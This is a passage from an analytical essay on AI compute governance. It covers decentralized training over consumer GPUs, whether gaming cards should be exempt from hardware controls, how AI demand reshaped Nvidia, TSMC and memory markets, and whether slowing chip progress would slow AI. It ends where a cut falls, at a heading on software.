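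The cards would then have to exchange data over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sending and receiving 32-bit corrections to all of DeepSeek-V3's weights takes about 8 days. Training the model involved about 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years over home connections. If each exchange could last no more than ten minutes, ordinary data parallelism could train a model with at most about 600 million weights.

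Owners also turn their PCs off or use the card for games. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts, and the whole PC perhaps 550. Three such PCs, which match one H100, use about 1.65 kilowatts, compared with 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of a server. Running one PC all month would use about 400 kilowatt-hours, costing $67 at 17 cents each, which few people would pay without getting something in return.

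A company could avoid most of these problems by buying the cards and putting them in one building. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU and offers three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But the license for Nvidia's gaming drivers, the software that operates the cards, prohibits use in data centers, though it doesn't stop someone from training a model at home. A company that ignores the license may lose support and warranty. Because the license is a private contract, it restrains a large American cloud company much more than a Chinese workshop.

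IAPS considers the technical obstacles manageable with enough engineering. It estimates that Chinese buyers could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, enough to train a model like GPT-4 quickly. But the cards would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing as China's own AI chips.

### Volunteers and training over the internet

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Volunteers let their PCs simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, so many people joined that the network reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. It would take only about 2,500 H100s to match that at their peak 16-bit speed, though the volunteers had older hardware and the simulations used higher precision.

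Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at this rate would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. But Folding@home's PCs worked on separate pieces of a simulation and seldom had to communicate. A training run on the same machines would have been much slower because they would have had to communicate more often.

Developers have since found ways to train with far less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centers from communities that train over the internet. The table shows three training runs by such communities.

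| Model | Weights | Text | Hardware | Total work | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | About 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | About 60 outside machines at a time, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, plus the organizer's own | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 63% of an H100 cluster's output for the same rated speed |

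(The last column mixes two measures. The first two entries count only time lost to communication, while the third also covers slow or idle cards.)

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of data parallelism in which participants rarely exchange updates. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent out the total change in its weights. It sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, each rounded to 2 bits, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This shrank the messages by a factor of more than 146, so an exchange took 70 seconds. A program tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose which ones to use, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded participants. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, better on some tests and worse on others. The training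 did not use gaming cards, and its machines, with eight B200s each, are far beyond what a household owns.

Pluralis-8B is therefore the better test of gaming hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's layers into seven groups and giving each machine one group. It compressed the data passing between groups about a hundredfold. Machines with the same group averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps as they trained, covering all the weights every 400 steps. New machines received these averages for 400 steps, then ran for another 100 before their results were used. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, the training error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

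Of the 330 outside machines that took part in Pluralis's project, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s. But participants needed at least 80 gigabytes of system memory, and the median machine had 504, far more than a gaming PC, so many were probably rented or professional servers. Pluralis also ran the first and last groups of the model's layers itself and supplied some machines for the other groups. All the GPUs together had a rated speed equal to that of about 40 H100s.

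These runs are tiny by frontier standards. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from 2026, used about 14 times as much computing as Covenant-72B and over 200 times as much as Pluralis-8B, and it was far from the largest run by then.

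Epoch AI estimates that internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that this will happen, because the organizers would have to gather enormous amounts of hardware. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table exceeded the largest that Epoch had already counted in 2025.

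Each participant also becomes less useful as more join. In experiments with the method used for INTELLECT-1, eight participants needed 1.5 times as much computing in total as one participant to train an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the computing needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much as a data center.

By a rough calculation, this leaves little of the home stock. The middle estimate includes about 4.5 million RTX 4090s and 5090s. If 1% of their owners joined a run and left their PCs on half the time, they would supply an average of about 7,400 H100-equivalents, or 4,600 at Agora's efficiency. One of Anthropic's data centers had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025. The calculation leaves out the efficiency lost with 45,000 participants, and Agora never admitted many more than 60 outside machines at a time.

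### Fine-tuning and running models at home

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, for example to make it better at medical questions or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. It takes far less computation than the original training. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in an hour. The card doesn't have enough memory to train all 8 billion weights in the usual way, so people typically freeze them and train a small set of added weights.

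Larger projects can train effectively over the internet if they use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the GPU time, and separate machines can do it with slightly outdated copies of the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used this method to improve an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating answers supplied four times as much computing as those doing the training.

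A model that fits on one card can run without a connection to any others. At 4 bits each, 32 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, half the memory of an RTX 5090. The card can read all of them about 110 times a second, which sets an upper limit of about 110 tokens per second for one user, faster than most people read.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers of small models often tune them to do well on standard tests, so the lag in ordinary use may have been longer. That measurement is also more than a year old. In Epoch AI's newer comparison, the best open-weight models of 2026 were only four months behind the best closed ones, but this included models too big for one card. Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights, for example, would fill nine RTX 5090s even at 4 bits per weight.

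Under a limit on accelerators, home users would still have the models they had already downloaded, but better models would arrive more slowly because the companies that train and publish them use data centers.

### Whether to exempt gaming cards

One proposal would attach security processors to AI chips, letting governments check or limit how owners use them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that gaming cards probably don't need these processors. They think training a leading model across home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale, and a buyer who took a big share of the supply would stand out. Governments could hardly recall the cards already sold, so restricting new ones would inconvenience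 ordinary buyers without stopping a small group of criminals.

As conditions of the exemption, Aarne and Petrie want reasonable efforts to stop anyone from stockpiling cards and to keep the cards poorly suited to large clusters, perhaps through a small tax on fast networking. They concede that criminals could still use gaming cards to fine-tune and run models, but expect little danger from this as long as the weights of powerful models stay secret. This assumption is the weakest part of their argument, because many developers publish their weights. Restricting gaming cards would not solve this problem either, since people could run the same models on rented servers.

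Sastry and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, warning that consumer hardware and the hardware used for worrying AI systems might become "less separable over time". They wrote that nothing fundamental rules out training on many linked gaming GPUs, whether in one building or across the internet, and that a determined developer might accept the loss of speed. If that happened, governments would have to rely more on measures other than controlling computing power.

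Software has since moved in the direction Aarne and Petrie feared. They called massively decentralized training technically infeasible, but Agora has now shown a small version of it. Gaming cards, however, have fallen further behind data center chips in both speed and memory bandwidth. In 2022 the H100 was three times as fast as the best gaming card in 8-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia's Rubin is about 21 times as fast as the RTX 5090. For frontier training, the evidence so far supports Aarne and Petrie's view.

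The exemption is harder to apply to small clusters. One proposed treaty would set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, or about 48 RTX 4090s by Baker and colleagues' ratio. Those cards would cost about $77,000 at their launch price. A player with one card is far below the limit, but a gaming café with one in each of 48 PCs would reach it without training anything. Every group of GPUs in the Covenant-72B run was above the limit, since eight B200s equal 18 H100s. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had well under one H100-equivalent each, so a limit on the hardware at each site could have missed that run entirely.

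## AI demand begins to steer the chip industry, 2022 to 2026

When Krizhevsky bought two gaming cards to train AlexNet, game players were paying for most of Nvidia's research, which they could not do now. In the financial year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia's gaming revenue was $2.8 billion and its data-center revenue was $339 million, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*. Ten years later the figures were $16.0 billion and $193.7 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The table gives figures for other years from the company's accounts, which did not separate gaming from other uses of GPUs in 2012.

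| Period ending | Gaming | Data center | Total revenue | Data-center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 (year) | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $4.1 billion | 5% |
| January 2016 (year) | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $5.0 billion | 7% |
| January 2020 (year) | $5.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 27% |
| January 2022 (year) | $12.5 billion | $10.6 billion | $26.9 billion | 39% |
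| January 2023 (year) | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 56% |
| January 2024 (year) | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion | $60.9 billion | 78% |
| January 2025 (year) | $11.4 billion | $115.2 billion | $130.5 billion | 88% |
| January 2026 (year) | $16.0 billion | $193.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 90% |
| October 2026 (quarter) | Not published | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion | 93% |

Gaming revenue includes cards bought by cryptocurrency miners and AI developers, and data-center revenue includes scientific supercomputers and network equipment. This overlap doesn't change the overall trend, because gaming revenue grew almost sixfold between 2016 and 2026, while data-center revenue grew more than 500-fold.

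In 2026, Nvidia stopped publishing a separate gaming figure and moved gaming into a category called Edge Computing. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) found that this category is the sum of the old ones for gaming, professional graphics, cars and other products. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts revenue from everything outside data centers at about $8.2 billion in the latest quarter. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the same quarter, most of which go to research and development. In the year that ended in January 2017, gaming revenue alone was nearly twice operating expenses.

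### Phones and computers at TSMC

TSMC has changed in the same way, but more slowly. In 2019 smartphones brought in 49% of its revenue and high-performance computing 30%, according to TSMC. The later figures come from Counterpoint Research's *TSMC's Quarterly High-performance Computing Sales Surpass Smartphones for First Time* (2022) and TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

| Period | High-performance computing | Smartphones |
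|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30% | 49% |
| First quarter of 2022 | 41% | 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 53% | 35% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 57% | 30% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 55% | 32% |

"High-performance computing" is a broad label that covers PC processors as well as AI accelerators. Counterpoint Research thought Apple was TSMC's biggest customer in this category in 2021, because of the chips in its Macs and iPads. AI therefore explains little of the change up to 2022 and most of it since. Phone companies' spending at TSMC has also grown, from an average of $4.2 billion a quarter in 2019 to about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

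Phone companies have usually been the first to use each new manufacturing process, and AI companies have followed two or three years later.

| TSMC process | First Apple phone chip | First Nvidia data-center GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometer | A12, 2018 | A100, 2020 |
| 5-nanometer | A14, 2020 | H100, 2022 |
| 3-nanometer | A17 Pro, 2023 | Rubin, 2026 |

One reason is the size of the chips. If a new process leaves an average of 0.2 fatal defects per square centimeter, scattered at random, about 82% of one-square-centimeter phone chips will work, but only 20% of eight-square-centimeter GPUs. If engineers reduce the defects to 0.05 per square centimeter, the figures rise to 95% and 67%. Phone buyers therefore paid for the period in which TSMC learned to reduce the defects in each process, and Nvidia adopted the process once it was reliable enough for very large chips.

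AI companies may no longer need to wait to use the newest chipmaking processes. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometer chips in late 2025, and AMD's MI455X accelerator already used them in 2026. AMD builds the accelerator from many smaller chips, so a defect ruins only one of them.

### How the largest buyer sets the specification

HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, shows how one customer can change a product that the whole industry has agreed on. JEDEC, the body where chip companies agree on common standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. Each stack of memory chips has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as before, and each connection carries up to 8 billion bits per second, for a total of up to about 2 trillion bytes per second.

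In March 2025 Nvidia announced that Rubin's memory would deliver 13 trillion bytes per second for the whole GPU, but it later raised the target to 22 trillion. Rubin has eight stacks of memory, so each must deliver 2.75 trillion bytes per second, and each connection about 10.7 billion bits per second, a third more than the standard required. A memory maker that only met the standard could not have supplied the largest buyer, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron worked toward Nvidia's figure.

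TSMC is also planning its advanced packaging around AI customers. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October 2026 earnings call, 张 reports that TSMC is mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once (858 square millimeters), and is developing packages 9 and 14 times that area. The largest would be about 11 centimeters square, too big for a phone.

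AI orders also keep older processes in demand. TSMC announced another 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. By then the process will be more than five years old, and the most expensive phones will probably use newer ones. Phone and PC companies can still use the processes TSMC develops next, such as A14, planned for 2028. But AI companies increasingly influence when factories open and what those factories can make.

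### How AI used up the memory

Ordinary PC memory and HBM both use DRAM chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge. Manufacturers make both from similar wafers, but Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM needs about three times as much wafer for the same number of bits. An HBM chip needs room for thousands of vertical wires that connect it to the chips above and below, and for the circuits that drive its wide connection to the processor. Stacking also wastes chips. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, only 78% of the stacks will work.

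Moving production to HBM therefore reduces the total supply of memory. If a manufacturer raises HBM's share of its wafers from 10% to 20% without using more wafers, its output of ordinary memory falls by 11%. Its total output in bits falls by 7%, because each wafer moved to HBM yields only a third as many bits as before. Manufacturers accepted this because HBM sold at much higher prices. They had also spent cautiously on new factories after prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, so they had little spare capacity when AI orders surged.

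HBM does not explain the whole shortage. Prices of solid-state drives (SSDs) have risen too, and SSDs use flash memory, which does not compete with HBM for wafers. AI data centers also need drives and ordinary memory, because every server has a conventional processor and stores data. AI companies were buying ordinary memory while their HBM orders were reducing its production.

Long-term contracts then made the change harder to reverse. Memory companies used to negotiate most prices every quarter. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026), from the hardware-review site Gamers Nexus, describes a move to agreements of three to five years that commit 50 to 70% of output to 5 to 16 customers. These percentages partly describe plans. Micron's 16 agreements covered only 20% of its DRAM and a third of its flash memory at the time, but the company expected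 them to reach half or more of its revenue. Samsung had signed contracts with its five largest data-center customers and intended to commit 60 to 70% of its capacity.

Such contracts shift any shortage onto other customers. If a supplier has promised 65% of its planned output and production falls 10% short, the other customers lose 29% of their supply. PC and phone makers can't easily build products without memory, so they bid against one another for what remains.

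### What players and phone buyers pay

Burke and colleagues compared retail prices in September 2026 with those of a year earlier. The table combines their figures with a mid-2026 price from PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* and a forecast by the market-research firm IDC.

| Product | Earlier price | Price in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB of fast DDR5, the current type of PC memory | $240 | $1,300 to $1,400 | 440 to 480% |
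| 32 GB of DDR5 (average) | | | 363% |
| 32 GB of DDR4, the previous type (average) | | | 294% |
| 2 TB SSD of the faster type (average) | | | 137% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | $1,999 at launch in January 2025 | Over $4,000 | More than 100% |
| Average smartphone | $455 in 2025 | $581 (forecast) | 28% |

AI developers also buy the RTX 5090, so expensive memory is probably only part of the reason its price doubled. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. At the higher average price, buyers would still spend about 6% more in total. The average may exaggerate the price increase for any one model, because manufacturers under pressure tend to drop their cheapest phones first.

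In August 2026, Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 or $150, depending on storage, and discontinued the 2-terabyte version. Sony had raised the price of the PlayStation 5 twice within a year. In his final earnings call as Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook called the rise in memory prices a "100-year flood".

Neither suppliers nor their customers expect quick relief. Micron said in December 2025 that supplies would stay tight beyond 2026. Microsoft expects the price of console memory and storage, already more than 2.5 times what it was, to double again by the fall of 2027. SanDisk has committed half of its 2027 flash output and two-thirds of its 2028 output to long-term contracts. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) still described the outlook for graphics cards as gloomy in November 2026. Memory makers benefit from the belief that the shortage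 will last, because it encourages customers to sign contracts, whereas Microsoft would rather pay less.

### What other users get in return

Gamers benefit from some AI spending. Their graphics cards use the tensor cores and software that Nvidia develops for AI, and Nvidia's gaming revenue was still rising when the company last published it. AI spending also helps TSMC develop manufacturing processes that later make phones and laptops faster. But buyers benefit only if they can afford the products, and manufacturers now have more profitable uses for scarce parts. The chip in the RTX 5090, a gaming card, also goes into the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that cost about $8,500 in 2025, more than four times the 5090's launch price. According to Wccftech, strong workstation sales raised Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue in early 2026, while expensive memory held back consumer PCs.

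Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory to PC owners for almost 30 years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that supply constraints would hold back gaming sales in early 2026 and beyond. TechSpot took this to mean that the usual mid-generation upgrade of Nvidia's gaming cards would not appear soon, if at all.

Scientific buyers face the same memory prices, in addition to the loss of 64-bit speed in AI chips. Burke and colleagues found that 512 gigabytes of server memory had risen from $4,200 to nearly $24,000. For a university cluster of 100 servers with that much memory each, the memory bill would rise from $420,000 to nearly $2.4 million. The higher figure is based on a reseller's asking price, and a university that buys from a large manufacturer should pay less. Still, research grants are usually fixed sums, so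 a laboratory would have to buy a smaller machine or rent one. An executive at the research firm TechInsights warned that some MRI scanners might become more expensive or not get built. There is still much less evidence of actual harm to research and medicine than there is about consumer prices.

Cloud companies gain when smaller buyers struggle to buy hardware. Amazon has said that expensive hardware will lead more customers to consider renting its servers. It can secure memory through long-term contracts that are not available to buyers the size of a university or small business.

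### If AI spending falls

Some observers regard the shortage as an ordinary memory cycle, and past cycles support this view. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, the new factories open at about the same time, and prices collapse. Micron's annual revenue fell from $30.4 billion in 2018 to $21.4 billion in 2020, recovered to $30.8 billion in 2022, and halved to $15.5 billion in 2023, when the company lost $5.8 billion. New supply is coming this time too. The Chinese company CXMT has increased its share of the world's DRAM revenue by six percentage points in a year, to 10%, although the US government is resisting its entry into the American market.

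Burke and colleagues fear that long contracts will end the cycle and with it the periods of cheap memory, while Samsung hopes they will make its business more stable. Both probably overestimate how much the contracts can do. If the largest AI companies all needed less memory, suppliers would have to renegotiate or risk ruining their best customers. Contracts could even make consumer prices less stable, since an unexpected surplus of 10% would increase the supply to customers without contracts by 29%.

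A fall in AI spending would therefore help PC and phone buyers at first. Memory makers could return wafers from HBM to ordinary memory within months, and each wafer would yield about three times as many bits. A sharp government limit on AI accelerators would probably have much the same effect.

The companies that expanded for AI would suffer if demand for it fell. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than a year's revenue at the current rate. If data-center sales halved, Nvidia would lose $54 billion in revenue a quarter, over six times what it earns from all its other sales. Investors are already nervous. Takahashi (2026), in *Nvidia's October quarter earnings hit $115.8B, up 103%*, reported that Nvidia's market value fell from $5.5 trillion to $3.72 trillion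 within a month in late 2026, partly because of a wider sell-off in AI stocks. Nvidia's sales had not fallen, however, and it forecast $130 billion for the next quarter.

The longer-term effect on other users is harder to predict. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about four times as much as in 2019. Much of that is for extra capacity that only AI companies need, so phone companies would not have to support all of it. They could not do so alone, since they were paying TSMC only about $40 billion a year in late 2025. Phone and PC buyers paid for new manufacturing processes before 2022 and could probably do so again, though perhaps with longer waits between new processes.

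## Whether slowing chip progress in general would slow AI

The same factories make AI chips and the processors in phones and PCs, so a government could try to slow AI by slowing progress in all of these chips. The essayist Gwern considered this approach in *Slowing Moore's Law*, written in 2012, the same year as AlexNet.

Gwern wanted to know whether anyone could delay brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. Estimates of the computing power required ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, so emulation seemed to depend on faster chips. AI designed from scratch seemed to depend more on mathematics and clever programming. Slower chips would make designed AI more likely to arrive first, which mattered to people who thought emulated brains would be dangerous. Deep learning is a form of designed AI, but it turned out to need enormous computing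 power, so chip policy now matters for it too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, over a thousand times the lowest estimate for emulating a brain.

Gwern thought governments could steer chip progress because so few companies could afford to make advanced chips. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Twenty manufacturers had mastered the old 130-nanometer process, but only five had mastered the newest processes of 2012. Regulation might push production into smaller, scattered factories, but Gwern expected these to be slower and more expensive, because manufacturers learn by making chips in huge numbers. Scattering the industry would then also slow progress.

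Gwern conceded that the policy would do serious harm. It would probably keep the cost of processing power from falling below a certain level, which would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap low-power devices. Many businesses had planned on another decade or more of falling prices, and slower economic growth leads to deaths. Gwern tried to show only that the policy was feasible, not that its benefits outweighed these harms. An earlier writer, Berglas, had proposed a moratorium on faster processors but later decided that nobody could restrict hardware effectively.

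### Hard disks after the Thai floods

Gwern used the October 2011 floods in Thailand, where about a quarter of the world's hard disks were made, to show that technical progress can suffer a lasting setback. In March 2011 Gwern had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte disk, or 29 gigabytes per dollar. A year later the best price was about 17 gigabytes per dollar. By September 2012 manufacturers were shipping as many disks as before the floods, but prices did not return to their old trend.

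Gwern took that trend to be Kryder's law, a halving every year, and used it to predict prices from August 2012, when a dollar bought 20 gigabytes. All four predictions were too optimistic. The cost per gigabyte at Backblaze, a backup company that buys disks in bulk, had fallen by only 45% in the two years before January 2011, or about 26% a year. The last column of the table applies that slower rate.

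| Date | Gwern's prediction (GB per dollar) | Actual | At Backblaze's earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 | 24 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 | 27 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 30 | 32 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 | 36 |

Disk prices were therefore falling almost as fast as before the floods, but from a higher starting point. Backblaze paid about 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not pay so little again until September 2013. The industry lost about two years of progress and did not make it up. Prices fell more slowly later, by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, but by then there were other causes. Mergers had reduced scores of manufacturers to three, and many buyers had moved from desktop PCs to tablets.

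The case applies only partly to processors, because the floods removed existing production while research continued, whereas a limit on chip progress would leave today's factories running and stop the next ones. AI chips offer a closer comparison. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went on one generation of Nvidia chips. Quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion over the same period, so AI computing grew very fast with almost no help from better hardware. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chip designers made up for the flat period quickly, unlike the disk makers, because they had already been working on the next product.

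### Spending, better hardware and longer runs

The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in computing.

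Part of the extra cost comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of total growth.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More spending per day of training (the remainder) | 2.4 | 54% |
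| Total | 5 | 100% |

These shares are approximate. The 90% range for performance per dollar, 1.36 to 1.66, would put its share between 19% and 31%. Hardware looks more important when measured per chip instead of per dollar, because faster chips also cost more. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with half of that growth coming from faster chips. But their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold.

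Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to growth in training compute before other factors do. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is a poor choice, since a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. It expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027.

### What a freeze would leave

Over longer periods, estimates of hardware progress are lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's data-center GPUs improved by 31% a year per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic and 41% in 16-bit, and an older Epoch AI estimate of 35% lies between the two. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.3- to 1.41-fold. The share of growth due to hardware is then

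ln 1.3 / ln 4.5 = 17% to ln 1.41 / ln 4.5 = 23%.

If performance per dollar stopped improving and spending continued as before, training compute would still grow by a factor of about 3.2 to 3.5 a year (4.5/1.41 to 4.5/1.3). A thousandfold increase would take 5.6 to 6 years instead of 4.6. Developers could shorten this delay by spending more.

The answer changes completely when spending levels off. The next table assumes that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year unless a government freezes it. It counts longer training runs as spending.

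| Growth in spending per year | Hardware's share of growth | Time to ten times the compute | The same with hardware frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 22% | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.5-fold | 45% | 3.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.1-fold | 78% | 5.3 years | 24 years |
| None | 100% | 6.8 years | Never |

Spending on AI computing was still growing in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about $640 billion. The whole industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but after that they can grow only as fast as total production. A freeze on chip progress would therefore have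 little effect now but a much larger one in several years.

The effect on the models' capability is harder to estimate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a measure from the research group METR, which is based on how long human programmers take to do the software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Losing 17% to 23% of the growth in computing power would then lengthen the doubling time to about eight and a half or nine months.

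Large slowdowns in spending matter more. OpenAI projects that the growth of computing will slow from about 2028. On that basis, they expect AI to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% reliability on such tasks would take seven years longer than the old trend implies. They tested the relationship on only two families of models, and it fitted fairly well.

### Smaller transistors and better designs

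Chips would keep improving even if a government stopped factories from making smaller transistors. Nvidia's specifications show how much the sources of that improvement vary from one generation to the next.

| Step | Increase in transistors | Increase in 16-bit matrix speed |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) to V100 (2017) | 1.4-fold | About 6-fold |
| V100 to H100 (2022) | 3.8-fold | 7.9-fold |
| H100 to B200 (2024) | 2.6-fold | 2.3-fold |

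The V100 got its speed from tensor cores, since its transistors were barely more densely packed than the P100's. The H100 gained mostly from smaller transistors, with almost four times as many as the V100 in the same area. The B200 used a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process, and Nvidia got most of the extra transistors by joining two large pieces of silicon. The B200 also added 4-bit arithmetic, but the table doesn't show that gain because it lists only 16-bit speeds.

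Some of these gains cannot continue for long, because the number of bits cannot keep falling and a designer can introduce tensor cores only once. But Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so most of its 49% a year does not come from shorter numbers.

Prices could also fall without any technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that Google gets about two and a half times as much performance per dollar from making its TPU v6e as a customer gets from buying Nvidia's GB300. This overstates Google's technical advantage, since Nvidia's price includes a large profit. If every company had to sell the same generation of chips for years, competition would probably reduce that profit, and AI developers would get more computing for their money.

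### Delays and chips already installed

Restrictions on chip research would take years to affect AI. TSMC already plans to introduce its A14 process in 2028. If the next process were due about two years later, a ban on developing anything newer than A14 would not affect the chips on sale until about 2030.

New chips also take time to replace old ones. In data from Pilz and colleagues, Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, had become the most common AI chip by 2023. The H100, launched in 2022, first provided more than half of installed performance in July 2024. The ban would therefore not affect most AI computing until the early 2030s, too late to help a government worried about an AI system expected in 2028.

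A limit on the number of chips would work sooner, though still gradually. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power sold so far. If factories then held output at that year's level, the installed total would grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, minus any chips that wore out.

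### Harm to other users

As long as AI spending is rising quickly, a general slowdown in chip progress would hurt most users more than AI developers, which is close to the opposite of selective slowing. A weather center or hospital with a fixed budget can increase its computing only through better hardware. If computing per dollar improves 1.3- to 1.41-fold a year, the same budget buys 3.7 to 5.6 times as much computing after five years, but under a freeze it would buy no more than before. An AI developer whose computing power would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year would still reach 330 to 500 times its original level under the freeze, instead of 1,800 times.

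Supporters can reply that nobody would lose the chips they have. Factories could go on making current processors, perhaps more cheaply once they had recovered the cost of their equipment, and many medical devices and household appliances already use chips made with old processes. Continued production would help people who need a basic phone or a simple controller, but not researchers who need a more detailed climate model or a larger simulation of a drug. Whether the researchers' loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, and on whether a narrower measure could achieve the same delay.

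### Countries that refuse

Gwern thought China was very unlikely to join such a plan because its government's main promise was economic growth, it distrusted international agreements, and it felt entitled to do whatever the West had done while it was developing. Gwern thought some of this might change by 2040. But since 2012, the United States has given China a stronger reason to refuse by restricting its access to advanced chips.

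A country that ignored the limit would still need years to reach the leading edge, because only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. This gives the complying countries some time. But a freeze would also stop the leading edge from advancing, so China's disadvantage, which grows under export controls, would shrink.

### Better software

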